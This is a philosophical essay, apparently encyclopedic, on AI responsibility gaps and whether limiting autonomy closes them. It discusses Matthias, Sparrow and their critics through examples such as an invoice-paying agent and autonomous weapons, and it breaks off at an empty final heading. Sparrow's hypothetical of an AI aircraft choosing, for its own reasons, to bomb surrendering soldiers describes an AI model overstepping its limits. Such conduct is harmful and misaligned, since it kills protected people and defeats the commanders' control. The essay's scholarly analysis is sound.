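# Whether restricting autonomy closes AI responsibility gaps

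## What is a responsibility gap, and why would it be a reason to limit autonomy?

A responsibility gap arises when it seems someone should be responsible for a harm, but no one meets the conditions for responsibility. Philosophers apply the term to companies, committees and governments as well as machines. Much of the current debate is about artificial intelligence (AI). It goes back to Andreas Matthias, who described the gap for learning machines in 2004, and Robert Sparrow, who extended the idea to autonomous weapons in 2007. Some who believe in these gaps, including Sparrow, conclude that people should limit machines' autonomy.

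Suppose a firm uses an AI agent, a program that takes actions such as sending money as well as producing text, to pay 1,000 invoices a day, and the agent pays a forged invoice for $40,000. The developer had tested the agent thoroughly, and in the tests it had caught forgeries of this kind. The firm had checked the agent's record, set sensible rules and reviewed a sample of payments every week. An attentive clerk would have noticed that the bank details did not match the supplier's, but the agent missed the mismatch, and nobody can work out why. The forger is to blame for the fraud. A clerk who approved the invoice would also have borne some blame, but no clerk was involved. Who is responsible for the payment?

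The AI agent itself is an unpromising candidate for responsibility. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press volume, argues that holding someone responsible has a point only if praise, blame or punishment can affect them, and that none of these can affect present machines. The ability to suffer would not be enough to make a machine responsible, since dogs feel pain and no one holds a dog responsible for knocking over a vase with its tail.

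### Kinds of responsibility

Part of the difficulty is that "responsible" has more than one meaning. A person is causally responsible for an outcome if she helped to bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion she had no reason to expect. She caused the explosion, but it does not follow that she is to blame. In the invoice case, several people are causally responsible for the payment, including the engineers who built the agent and the manager who bought it.

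A person is blameworthy if she deserves blame or punishment because of her own fault. She is answerable for a harm if others may rightly ask her to explain and justify it, whether or not she deserves blame. The firm's finance director may owe the owners an account of why a machine was paying invoices at all, even if buying it was a sound decision. Liability is a legal duty to pay or to bear a penalty, and it doesn't always depend on fault. A court might make the developer refund the $40,000 without finding that anyone there did wrong. A forward-looking duty concerns what someone ought to do from now on. After the forged invoice, the firm has a duty to find out what happened and to tighten its checks.

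A gap can exist while several of these are in place. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* even suggests that developers' duties grow when they hand decisions to a system whose output they cannot predict. A blameworthy person seems to be missing or, for some writers, an answerable one. Da Silva's overview of the literature, *Responsibility Gaps* (2024), points out that making someone liable may compensate a victim without closing the moral gap, because the person who pays may not be responsible for the harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, treat the gap as several distinct problems. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) rejects the current concept as defective and proposes two more precise ones.

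A harm can lack a culprit without creating a responsibility gap. Da Silva notes that when a storm destroys a house despite all reasonable precautions, everyone in the debate agrees that looking for a responsible person would be a mistake. The invoice differs from the storm because a human who had made the same payment would have been responsible for it. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich includes this comparison in his definition of a gap. There is also no gap when someone is responsible but hasn't been identified. Whoever dropped chewing gum on the pavement is responsible for the next pedestrian's ruined shoe, even if nobody ever finds out who it was.

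Harms that many people contributed to are harder to classify. The ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized outside Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. The philosopher Philip Pettit treats the disaster as a case of missing responsibility, since the courts failed to find individuals who were seriously enough at fault. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* instead holds that several people were responsible and that their shares are difficult to work out. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a gap. Da Silva, like Pettit, thinks there is a gap even when people are responsible, if they are responsible for less than the harm seems to call for. The argument for limiting autonomy usually starts from cases in which nobody is responsible at all.

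### The control and epistemic conditions

The usual explanation for why nobody would be responsible appeals to two conditions on moral responsibility. Under the control condition, a person is responsible for an outcome only if she could influence it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) explains that it makes no sense to blame someone for an accident she could not have avoided by acting differently. Under the epistemic condition, the person must also have known, or been able to foresee, what her actions would cause.

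Philosophers disagree about how strict the epistemic condition is. Some hold people responsible only for consequences they actually foresaw, while others include whatever they could reasonably have foreseen; the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* sets out both views. Philosophers also disagree about how specific the foresight has to be. It was fairly obvious that a system paying 1,000 invoices a day would eventually pay a bad one, but no one at the firm could have foreseen that it would pay this one on this day. The manager who bought the agent therefore easily meets the epistemic condition if foreseeing the type of harm is enough, but fails it if she had to foresee the particular harm.

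The control condition leaves similar room. Nobody could have stopped the payment, but somebody had decided to let the agent run unsupervised. Philosophers use the term "tracing" for carrying responsibility back from a moment when a person lacked control or knowledge to an earlier moment when she had them. A pilot who skips the pre-flight checklist can be to blame for the crash that follows, even if by then she can do nothing about it. But the pilot was at fault when she skipped the checklist, whereas the firm made its decision carefully. Tracing therefore makes the manager a candidate for responsibility but does not yet make her blameworthy.

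### What "autonomy" means

The autonomy relevant to responsibility gaps is the extent to which a system interprets a situation itself, chooses actions and carries them out without human approval. Writers on the subject often mean only one part of this, or something else.

Many people use "autonomy" to mean acting without approval. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define it in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. They grade it by the role left to the user, who may be an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or, at the highest level, observer. In this sense, autonomy is a design decision and gives little indication of the agent's ability. The invoice agent would be less autonomous on a Monday, when a clerk has to approve each payment, than on a Tuesday, when she only watches the log.

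Others use "autonomy" to mean learning and the unpredictability that comes with it. A system may adapt to its surroundings until its makers cannot predict what it will do. A learning system may be highly autonomous in this sense even if it asks before every step, whereas a fixed program that nobody supervises is not.

Breadth of permission is also distinct from autonomy. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) separates autonomy from "action space", its term for the tools, permissions and systems an agent can reach. Feng and colleagues imagine an agent that runs all day in the background with no one watching but can only call a calculator, which would worry few people.

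Finally, some writers call a system fully autonomous only if it has goals of its own. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, borrow a scale on which a level 1 system achieves the objectives people set for it, a level 2 system adapts to changes in its environment, and a level 3 system develops its own objectives. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) instead classifies systems by whether anyone retains authority over the pursuit of their goals, regardless of where the goals came from. On this view, an invoice agent that the firm can overrule is a delegate, however cleverly it works.

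These differences matter because each kind of autonomy affects responsibility differently. When a system acts without approval, people lose a chance to control it. When it learns, its behavior becomes harder to foresee. Broad permissions increase the size and variety of the harms it could cause. A system with goals of its own would raise the question of whether the machine itself could be responsible, which hardly arises for software that pays bills. A rule aimed at one kind of autonomy may do nothing about the others. For example, requiring a clerk's signature adds a checkpoint but doesn't make the agent more predictable.

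Formal measures of autonomy can conflict with other scales. In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) score agents on four scales running from 0 towards 1. Epistemic autonomy is how independent an agent's beliefs are of its supervisor's, evaluative autonomy is the distance between its objectives and hers, and social autonomy is the share of its communications that it starts without direction. Executive autonomy is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the agent's action is one the supervisor would have been likely enough to take herself. An invoice agent that never consults anybody and always does what the clerk would have done therefore scores zero for executive autonomy but ranks at the top of Feng and colleagues' scale. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that the field has no standard way to measure degrees of autonomy, which is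 a problem for an argument that autonomy should be kept below a certain level.

### The gap argument

The argument for restricting autonomy because no one would be responsible appears most plainly in writing on weapons. Christof Heyns, then a United Nations special rapporteur, wrote in a 2013 report on lethal autonomous robots that if the nature of a weapon makes responsibility for its consequences impossible, its use should be considered unethical and unlawful. Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that Austria, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Guatemala and other states had also raised the accountability gap at United Nations talks on autonomous weapons.

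An autonomy limit is any rule that requires human approval, narrows what a system may do, or forbids a level of autonomy outright. To get from responsibility gaps to such a rule takes five premises:

1. Above some level of autonomy, some harms have no responsible person.
2. Keeping autonomy below that level leaves a responsible person for every harm (the closure premise).
3. Responsibility gaps are bad, or wrong to allow.
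4. Nothing less costly than a limit would secure a responsible person.
5. The gain from closing the gaps outweighs what limiting autonomy costs.

Therefore, the system's autonomy should be limited.

If premise 1 is false, there is no gap for a limit on autonomy to close. Recent work on AI agents gives the premise some support. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns of agents with no human operator and of a large volume of economic activity for which no entity is responsible. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents producing outcomes for which "no single human actor can reasonably claim responsibility". That is weaker than saying no one is responsible, since several people may share a responsibility that none of them could claim alone.

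The closure premise does not follow from premise 1, though it seems to, which makes it easy to overlook. High autonomy might create gaps while low autonomy fails to prevent them, and if Pettit is right about the Herald of Free Enterprise, a gap can arise with no autonomous machine aboard. If premise 2 is false, the firm could limit autonomy and still have no one responsible for a forged invoice. Tibebu and Shemtaga prove something close to the first two premises inside a mathematical model. Above a threshold of autonomy, in groups where people and AI agents influence one another in a loop, no way of dividing responsibility among individuals satisfies four requirements they regard as minimal; below the threshold, they construct divisions that do. But whether such a division exists is a different question from whether any person deserves blame, so the theorem does not establish the moral premises.

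The argument needs premise 3 because closing harmless gaps would gain nothing. It matters whether the premise calls gaps "bad" or "wrong". Someone who thinks they are merely bad must weigh them against the benefits of autonomy. Under Heyns's stricter formula, a weapon that rules out responsibility is unlawful whatever its advantages, so premise 5 holds almost automatically. Few people would apply that rule to an AI system that handles invoices.

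Premise 4 fails if a less restrictive arrangement would also close the gap, even if the rest of the argument is true. Heyns himself listed several such arrangements. States could assign responsibility in advance, split it between the possible bearers, change the rules on commanders' responsibility, or require recording devices and a review of the footage after every lethal use. Similarly, the firm might have a director agree, before the agent pays its first bill, to answer for the agent's mistakes.

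*Agents of Chaos* acknowledges that restricting autonomy sacrifices some of the value of such agents, though it calls restriction critical for unguarded deployments. At two minutes an invoice, checking 1,000 a day takes over 33 hours of work, or about four full-time clerks. In a rich country, preventing one $40,000 loss a year would not cover their wages, so a firm could accept premises 1 to 4 and still sensibly decline the limit. If the agent were dosing patients, the checks would be worth the wages.

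### What a limit can do

Whether the argument works also depends on what a limit on autonomy achieves. A limit can prevent the harm, give a person real control over it, or merely provide someone to blame, and these are easy to confuse.

Preventing harms makes responsibility gaps rarer but doesn't fill the ones that still occur. If the firm bars the agent from paying anything above $5,000, it keeps the $40,000, and nobody needs to be responsible for a loss that never happened. But if the agent pays a forged invoice for $4,000, the firm is no better able to say who is responsible than it was before it set the limit.

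Now suppose that every payment above $5,000 goes to a clerk who sees the supplier's record, has time to make a phone call, and can refuse the payment without getting in trouble with her manager. She can stop the payment and find out what she is approving, so if she carelessly lets the forgery through, she meets both the control condition and the epistemic condition.

The firm could instead send her all 1,000 invoices a day, each showing a payee and an amount. In an eight-hour shift, she has less than 30 seconds for each. Her name is on the $40,000 payment, but she had no realistic chance of catching it, so she isn't to blame and the responsibility gap remains. *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes a similar case, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s. One operator testified that she had grown used to its many cryptic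 error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. She tended to ignore them, so she did not notice when the machine was set to overdose a patient.

Only real control restores responsibility, and even real control doesn't guarantee that someone is to blame for a harm. The clerk with the telephone may do everything right and still approve a payment because of a perfect forgery. She is answerable for the payment, since she can explain what she checked and why she approved it, but she is not blameworthy. Because careful people make mistakes too, a closure premise is false if it requires a blameworthy person for every harm, though it might be true if it requires only an answerable one.

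## What did Matthias and Sparrow argue?

Matthias and Sparrow both defend premise 1 of the gap argument, but for different reasons, and only Sparrow concludes that people should not use the machines.

### Matthias on machines that learn

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias begins with the control condition for responsibility, which he takes to include knowing the relevant facts.

Matthias argues that the operating manual of an ordinary machine determines who has control of it. The manual lists what the machine will do in normal use, so an operator can predict the results of her choices, and she accepts responsibility for them by switching the machine on. If the machine departs from its specification, the manufacturer is responsible. The manual need not be written down. Everyone knows how a candle behaves, so a man who burns down his house with one is responsible for the fire, unless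 the candle exploded, in which case the manufacturer is responsible.

Matthias argues that nobody is responsible for some accidents. He imagines a NASA technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by radio, with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. In a sandstorm, the vehicle falls into a hole. He says nobody is responsible for this, and society shares the cost of such accidents through means such as taxation and insurance.

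Matthias then changes the example so that the vehicle learns. It stores images of the ground it crosses and estimates of how easy it was to cross, then steers around ground that looks like the difficult stretches. This vehicle also falls into a hole, though the technician gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the method was sound, that she implemented it correctly, and that the vehicle chose its route using data it gathered on Mars. No manual could have described the behavior in advance, because the vehicle learned it in use. The manufacturer has therefore lost control without passing it to the operator.

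Matthias thinks this loss happened gradually as programming changed. A programmer who writes every line of a program can inspect and correct it, so she is responsible for its errors. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so its makers can only test it and watch what it does. In reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and error, so mistakes are part of how it learns. An elevator system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower, for example, has to keep trying things out while people are riding in it.

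Suppose such an elevator leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at considerable cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the minimum, but it could not have predicted or prevented this particular wait. Matthias concludes that blaming the manufacturer would be unjust. He writes that even if 97% of elevators perform close to their best, this doesn't guarantee against errors, so it doesn't help in deciding who is responsible.

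This conclusion depends on the strict reading of the epistemic condition, since the manufacturer surely knew that some passengers would wait a long time. In a footnote, Matthias accepts that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the elevators if it failed to advertise the dangers, but he calls this "a different point" and adds that there may have been no safer system to sell. Philosophers who deny the gap tend to treat responsibility for selling the elevators and responsibility for what the elevators do as the same issue.

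The steered vehicle raises another problem for the gap argument. If Matthias is right that nobody was responsible for losing it, even though a human chose its every move, then low autonomy doesn't guarantee that someone is responsible, though the closure premise requires that it does. It also isn't obvious why the learning vehicle is a worse problem than the steered one. Matthias's answer seems to be that society can cope with occasional blameless accidents, but learning machines will cause more and more of them, until the ordinary rules of responsibility and liability no longer work.

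### Why Matthias did not ask for limits

Matthias also discusses a program that looks for lung cancer in microscope images of biopsies. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but this led to more false alarms, which can cost patients money and cause them great distress. Matthias rejects what he calls the "trivial solution" of having a pathologist check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, because the program is meant for places, such as poor rural areas, that have no experienced pathologist. He says nobody would need such machines if an expert could work alongside each one.

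That claim is right about the rural clinic but too strong in general. A hospital with a pathologist might still want a program to sort a thousand slides so she can spend her time on the suspicious ones.

His more general doubt about supervision is harder to answer. Sometimes the machine has information that the human lacks, as with radar-based flight control. Sometimes it works too fast and handles too many variables for a human to follow, as when one program runs 16 elevators in a 90-floor building. In these cases, a person who approved each decision would be taking responsibility for decisions she could not judge.

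Matthias doesn't recommend giving up the machines either. He calls that "not a realistic option" because tasks such as traffic control and planetary exploration are too complicated for simpler programs. He accepts that gaps exist and are bad, but he rejects premise 5 of the gap argument because he thinks people would lose too much without the machines. He wants moral practice and the law to change instead. His book *Automaten als Träger von Rechten* (2008) ("Machines as Bearers of Rights") is subtitled "a plea for a change in the law". Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin (2020) explain in *Philosophische Überlegungen zur Verantwortung von KI* that the change would make certain learning machines themselves liable under civil and criminal law.

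Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin reply that the law can already make someone pay when nobody was at fault. Matthias is vulnerable to this objection because he mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. But compensation alone would not close the moral responsibility gap.

### Sparrow on weapons that choose

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft directed by a sophisticated AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. Sparrow stipulates that the AI had full information and acted for reasons, not because of a malfunction or targeting error. Its reasons might be that guarding prisoners takes resources, or that the bombing would frighten other soldiers. A human who did the same would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try when an AI does it.

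The programmers are responsible if they were negligent, but they may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case whoever sends it into battle takes on the risk. More importantly, a system that learns from experience can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving their care.

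Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible. An artillery officer knows that shells can land off target, and she is responsible when they do. Sparrow accepts this comparison if a weapon's autonomy means only that it is somewhat unpredictable. But he thinks autonomy must mean more than that, because people expect smart weapons to hit the right target more reliably than dumb ones. An autonomous weapon differs from a shell because it chooses its targets. The officer's orders influence that choice but don't determine it, and he argues that at some point it becomes unfair to blame her for it.

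The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow holds that a thing can be responsible only if punishing it makes sense, and that punishment has to make the offender suffer. Docking a machine's wages, locking it up or destroying it would be punishment only if the machine suffered in a way that called for sympathy and punishing it by mistake would be a serious wrong. A machine like that would be a moral person, so sending it to war would be no better than sending a human soldier. Sparrow doubts that any machine will ever meet these conditions, but The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that future military robots could be blameworthy.

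So the weapon is autonomous enough that no one else is responsible for what it does, yet it isn't responsible itself. Sparrow uses child soldiers to show that this combination is possible. Children make their own decisions in battle, so the adults who send them do not control them. But children don't fully understand the morality of what they do, so punishing them is inappropriate. This problem doesn't depend on children being unreliable, since a child assassin, Sparrow remarks, might be a surer way to kill a particular enemy than a bomb dropped from a great height. He expects robots to become something between tools and moral agents and to remain so for the foreseeable future.

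Sparrow's case against the weapon also depends on a premise about war, that a war is just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, civilian deaths above all. He argues that killing people when nobody takes responsibility for the decision treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. The premise also has a practical basis, because courts cannot prosecute war crimes if no one can identify the criminals. Sparrow accepts that no one is to blame for some accidents. He objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible, and he thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines. His argument therefore needs only a weaker closure premise, that a responsible person can usually be found when humans make the decision.

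Sparrow sees no solution except for the army to simply declare the officer responsible, but he thinks it unjust to punish her for something she could not control. He concludes that deploying these weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame. In a later interview, *The Ethical Challenges of Military Robots* (2010), Sparrow came closer to choosing between these injustices. He said that if armies use weapons with something like genuine artificial intelligence, they must either hold a human strictly liable, meaning liable without fault, or keep a human in the loop.

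### Sparrow's doubts about human oversight

*Killer Robots* has a section on the seemingly easy solution of keeping a human in the loop. In 2002, when the US Army was planning a largely robotic force called Future Combat Systems, Sparrow contacted the program's manager, who was quick to insist that a human would approve any decision to open fire. Sparrow grants that such a rule "will avoid the dilemmas described here in the short-to-medium term". This is a large concession, because it means that limiting autonomy would work for a while.

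Sparrow doesn't expect the limit to last. The advantages that lead armies to build these weapons also give them a reason to let the weapons fire unsupervised. Air combat is becoming so fast that a human may not have time to decide. An enemy can jam the link between a weapon and its overseer, and might disable a whole robot force at once by destroying the communications network. A weapon that has to wait for approval would be at a disadvantage against one that doesn't, so once one country fields weapons that don't wait, the others have a strong incentive to follow. In the 2010 interview, Sparrow called the military's promise that there will always be a human in the loop a "politically expedient fiction".

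These are predictions about what armies will do. They don't show that human approval fails to make anyone responsible while it lasts, and they also weaken Sparrow's own conclusion. A government that would abandon human approval to avoid losing a war is unlikely to give up autonomous weapons because of a philosophical argument that they are unfair. A rule requiring approval and a ban on the weapons would each probably need a treaty. In *Robots and respect* (2016), which makes a separate case against the weapons based on respect for the enemy's humanity, Sparrow says that a global treaty may be the only way to stop countries from developing them. A treaty could require human approval instead, though a country might be able to break that rule overnight by changing the software.

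Sparrow's last point about oversight applies even without competition. A fighter pilot receives more data than she can interpret, so engineers were developing systems to interpret it for her. The computer analyzes the radar signals and displays each object as an icon that shows whether it is probably friend or foe, how threatening it is and where it is heading. The pilot then decides whether to fire. Sparrow asks whether she is responsible for shooting down a plane that the computer wrongly marked as hostile. He thinks a version of the original problem has returned, even though a human made the final decision.

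Pilots have always relied on instruments, however, and no one thinks a faulty altimeter makes decisions. The icons raise Sparrow's special problem only if the computer's classification is a decision in its own right. Even if it isn't, the pilot may not meet the epistemic condition, because she has no way to check the icon. The clerk would be in the same position if the invoice agent reported that the bank details matched and she could not look them up.

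Some writers suggest that a weapon could act alone in easy cases and consult a human in hard ones. Sparrow replies that recognizing a hard ethical case takes as much judgment as resolving it. In his 2010 interview, he gives the example of an enemy tank, which is normally a legitimate target, but not if it has just started towing a bus full of schoolchildren. A machine that attached no importance to the bus would not consult a human. This objection does not apply when a crude rule, like the firm's $5,000 threshold, can select cases for review, because the agent need not know which ones are suspicious.

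### Does autonomy push responsibility away?

Sparrow's argument depends on the claim that the more autonomous a machine is, the less anyone else can be responsible for what it does. This is false as a general claim about agents. A woman who hires an assassin is responsible for the murder, even though the assassin is a fully autonomous adult. Sparrow concedes in a note that he is oversimplifying, since other people can be responsible for an agent's circumstances or for helping the agent. But he maintains that autonomous agents author their own actions, and that this prevents us from attributing those actions to others.

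The claim is more plausible when the agent does something that nobody asked for. In the 2010 interview, Sparrow points out that a commander is less responsible for her troops' crimes if they disobeyed her and she did everything feasible to prevent it. Responsibility then passes to the troops. If she is excused because the soldiers are responsible instead, she has no such excuse when she uses a machine that can't be responsible. If she is excused because she took every precaution, she would be equally excused for an accident with an ordinary shell. The weapon's autonomy doesn't excuse her by itself under either explanation.

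"Autonomous" can mean that a machine operates independently and somewhat unpredictably, or that it is the author of its actions in the way a person is. Noorman and Johnson, in *Negotiating autonomy and responsibility in military robots*, complain that people use the word metaphorically and therefore often treat a robot's autonomy as a black box. *Killer Robots* moves between the two senses. When Sparrow argues that the programmers are not responsible, he relies on the machine's independence, stressing that they could neither control nor predict the outcome. When he turns to the commander, he says that unpredictability would not be enough to clear him, and appeals to authorship instead, on the grounds that the weapon really chooses its targets. Learning may well make a machine independent, but showing that it is the author of its actions takes a further argument.

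Child soldiers are meant to show that something can be enough of an author of its actions to clear others of responsibility without being responsible itself. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, deny that the example works. Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, abducted children in central Africa and armed them, and he is clearly responsible for the people they killed. Because Kony wanted unjust killings, Simpson and Müller add a more innocent case. An adult who lets a learner driver take the car out alone is negligent and responsible for what happens. They accept that responsibility gaps occur elsewhere. In 1993, two ten-year-olds in Britain abducted and murdered the toddler James Bulger. Assuming that the boys' parents could not have foreseen the murder, Simpson and Müller say, no one is fully morally responsible for his death.

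I think this defeats the comparison with child soldiers but leaves open the case of machines that perform well. Arming a child is negligent because everyone knows that children aren't competent to use weapons. But an army might test an autonomous weapon for years and find that it spares surrendering soldiers more reliably than human pilots do. Using that weapon would not be negligent in the same way, and neither was the firm's decision to use a carefully tested invoice agent.

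Sparrow has since clarified that he meant his argument to be narrow. In the 2010 interview he distinguished remote-controlled weapons, for which the operator is responsible, from automatic ones, which he compared to landmines. He counted a machine without consciousness or volition as automatic, however sophisticated its computer, and said that some person is usually responsible for it. *Killer Robots* was about a robot that really decides to kill, and he said that no military robot of the time came anywhere near that. He said much the same in *Interview with Robert Sparrow on Autonomous Weapon Systems and Respect in Warfare* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2016), where he described the earlier work as hypothesizing a kind of machine agency that interrupts the attribution of responsibility.

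This largely answers the charge of equivocation, but it puts Sparrow at odds with Matthias. On Matthias's account, the invoice agent creates a responsibility gap because nobody could predict or control its mistake. Sparrow compares a machine that is merely unpredictable to artillery, and holds that those who use it remain responsible. Today's AI agents can plan and give reasons for what they do, which brings them closer to Sparrow's imagined robot than anything he was describing in 2010. But his argument applies to them only if their decisions are their own, which is a separate question.

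### From war to ordinary life

Sparrow's premise about just war is also hard to apply to the invoice agent. The firm lost money through a system it chose to use. Nobody decided to kill anyone, there is no war crime to prosecute, and it would be strange to call the payment an insult to anyone's humanity.

The other half of his dilemma transfers more easily. Punishing the manager for a payment she could not have prevented would be unfair, just as punishing the officer would be. Matthias ends his paper with the same concern about civilian machines. This unfairness is a reason not to punish the manager, but it is a reason to limit the agent only if it is also wrong for no one to be responsible for the harm. That is easier to believe when the harm is grave. If a hospital's AI gave a patient a fatal dose, the patient's family could ask who was responsible and what their reasons were, much as a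 dead soldier's relatives might.

Sparrow takes nearly the opposite view of autonomy in cars, although they also kill people. In *When human beings are like drunk robots*, Sparrow and Howard (2017) argue that it is unethical to sell driverless cars while they are less safe than human drivers, but that human driving will be unethical once driverless cars pose less risk to third parties. In the full text, which Monash University (2018) submitted to Australia's National Transport Commission, they say that human driving should then be illegal. They also warn against relying on human supervisors. A person supervising a car that is 99.9% reliable will soon stop paying attention, and will then need at least two seconds, and perhaps more than 30, to understand the situation and take over.

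They also find no responsibility gap on the roads. All cars running the same software have, in effect, the same driver, so the engineering team is responsible, "ethically if not legally", for every accident the cars are involved in. This is hard to reconcile with Sparrow's view that the weapon's programmers are not responsible, unless the cars lack the agency he imagined in the weapon. If they do lack it, his argument from responsibility gives no reason to limit the autonomy of driverless cars, or of an invoice agent that has no more agency than they do. Anyone who wants to limit such systems because no one would be responsible has to rely on Matthias's version of premise 1 and explain why he was wrong to think the limits would mean giving up too much.

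## Is there always a person responsible for what a machine does?

Many philosophers reject premise 1 of the gap argument. They accept that a machine can cause harm that nobody intended or could have predicted in detail, but they think someone is still responsible for it. They disagree about why. Some point to the person who uses the machine, and others to the decision to deploy it, to the standards that engineers and regulators set, or to a duty to account for harm that one has caused. These explanations all work well when somebody was careless, but the forged invoice is a harder case because the developer and the firm both took reasonable care.

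### Tools, subordinates and partners

One way to deny premise 1 is to say that an autonomous machine is just a more sophisticated tool, and that it creates no more of a responsibility gap than a hammer does. Schieman defends this view of autonomous weapons in *The Soldier's Share*. He argues that a weapon can only carry out tasks that someone has delegated to it, and does not govern itself as a person does. On his view, responsibility therefore stays with the people who delegate, who ought to know what the machine cannot do.

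Schieman supports this with the case of Steven Green, one of a group of American soldiers who murdered an Iraqi girl and her family. The army had waived its rules to enlist Green despite his criminal record. He told a combat stress team four times that he wanted to kill Iraqis, and said much the same to his battalion commander. Green was to blame for the murders, but so were the superiors who left him on duty, and their blame does not reduce his. Schieman thinks they might have been negligent even if Green had killed no one. He compares Green, who could not or would not tell fighters from civilians, with a capable machine that has no moral understanding.

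The comparison is limited because Green's superiors had plenty of warning. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that Schieman cites holds superiors responsible for a subordinate's crime if they had information that should have alerted them to it and failed to take all feasible measures to prevent it. It doesn't hold a commander responsible if she had no such information or did everything feasible. Sparrow had this kind of commander in mind when he said it would be unfair to punish her for what an autonomous weapon did. Schieman responds, "so much the worse for fairness". He says that command has always been a heavy burden and that only commanders can set the conditions for killing lawfully. That may be a good reason for an army to hold its commanders to a harsh standard, but it doesn't show that a careful commander deserves blame. The argument is also hard to extend to a manager who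 buys invoicing software.

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, accepts that self-driving cars and military robots are fairly sophisticated agents, but denies that they act independently of people. He sees them as taking part in collaborations that humans initiate, supervise and manage, and concludes that there is much less room for responsibility gaps than many ethicists think. The invoice agent fits this description because the firm gave it its task, wrote its rules and can switch it off.

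In replies to Nyholm, Köhler and de Jong both question whether "collaboration" is the right word. Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, agrees that people supervise these machines but denies that people and machines act together, so he thinks we should not use theories of shared action to find the responsible person. de Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, points to cases where several people are involved but have no obvious shared project. The developer who built the invoice agent and the manager who bought it, for example, may never have met.

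A further problem is that senior partners are not usually to blame for everything their juniors do. If an architect's well-trained assistant makes a careless error in a drawing, and the architect checked the work as thoroughly as anyone could expect, most of the blame belongs to the assistant. If software makes the same error, no one bears the assistant's share of the blame, and calling the software a junior partner doesn't solve this problem.

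The tool view has the practical advantage of keeping attention on people. An article on AIhub warns that explaining a failure by a system's "autonomous nature" distracts from human decisions about training, permissions and deployment. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, considers the most pressing danger to be commanders using machines as a pretext for giving up their own responsibility for judgment. Both warnings matter when someone wants to hide a bad decision, but they don't identify anyone to blame when the decisions were good.

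### Tracing responsibility to the decision to deploy

Tracing gives a more precise reason to hold deployers responsible. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. He cannot control the car during the seizure, but he knew he might have one, weighed that risk against his wish to drive, and chose to drive. The chapter concludes that he is responsible for the injury, and that the same reasoning applies to a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon or a person who travels in a self-driving car.

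Himmelreich reaches a similar conclusion. As Oimann and Tollon explain in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2024), he argues that even if a commander has no control over whether a weapon inflicts a particular harm, she controls the risk of that harm because she could have left the weapon in its hangar. In his view, this control is enough for others to hold her responsible fairly.

This directly challenges Matthias, who set aside the decision to sell a learning machine as a separate issue. Those who rely on tracing consider the decision to release the machine central.

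Tracing still requires foresight. The chapter argues that users of weapons and cars can foresee the kinds of accident that may happen, though not when or where, and that they have a duty to find out if they don't know. It concedes that a gap may remain when the consequences are unforeseeable. Paying a forged invoice is about the most predictable mistake an invoice agent can make. But suppose the agent also has email access and reports an honest supplier to the police for fraud. The manager might have foreseen that an agent with email could do *something* harmful. If that is enough, the epistemic condition excludes almost nothing, since anyone who uses a machine knows something might go wrong. If the manager must foresee more than that, agents with broad permissions will produce harms that tracing doesn't cover.

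The epileptic driver also seems guilty partly because of how the example is set up. Most people would think it reckless to drive with a serious risk of a seizure. Suppose instead that he has had no seizures for ten years, takes his medication, and has his doctor's permission to drive, so that he is no more dangerous than other drivers. He still chose to drive knowing that a seizure was possible, but blaming him now seems harsh. So in the original example, he seems to be at fault for taking an unreasonable risk, not simply for taking a risk.

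In a doctoral thesis on delegating to autonomous systems, Porter argues that harm is attributable to the people who decided to delegate, even if they later lost control and could not have known what the system would do, but that they are blameworthy only if the purpose of delegating did not justify the risk. The firm had a sensible purpose for delegating and the risk was small, so on this account the payment is attributable to the manager and her colleagues, but none of them is to blame.

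Some who deny the gap also accept that machines can dilute responsibility. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* compares a soldier who shoots someone with a pistol to one who orders a drone to fire after a manufacturing defect has led it to identify the wrong man. It says the second soldier is still responsible, but probably less so, because he relied on the drone's information. Da Silva counts it as a gap when people are responsible for less than the harm seems to call for, so by that definition this position would not deny gaps.

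### How much failure is acceptable?

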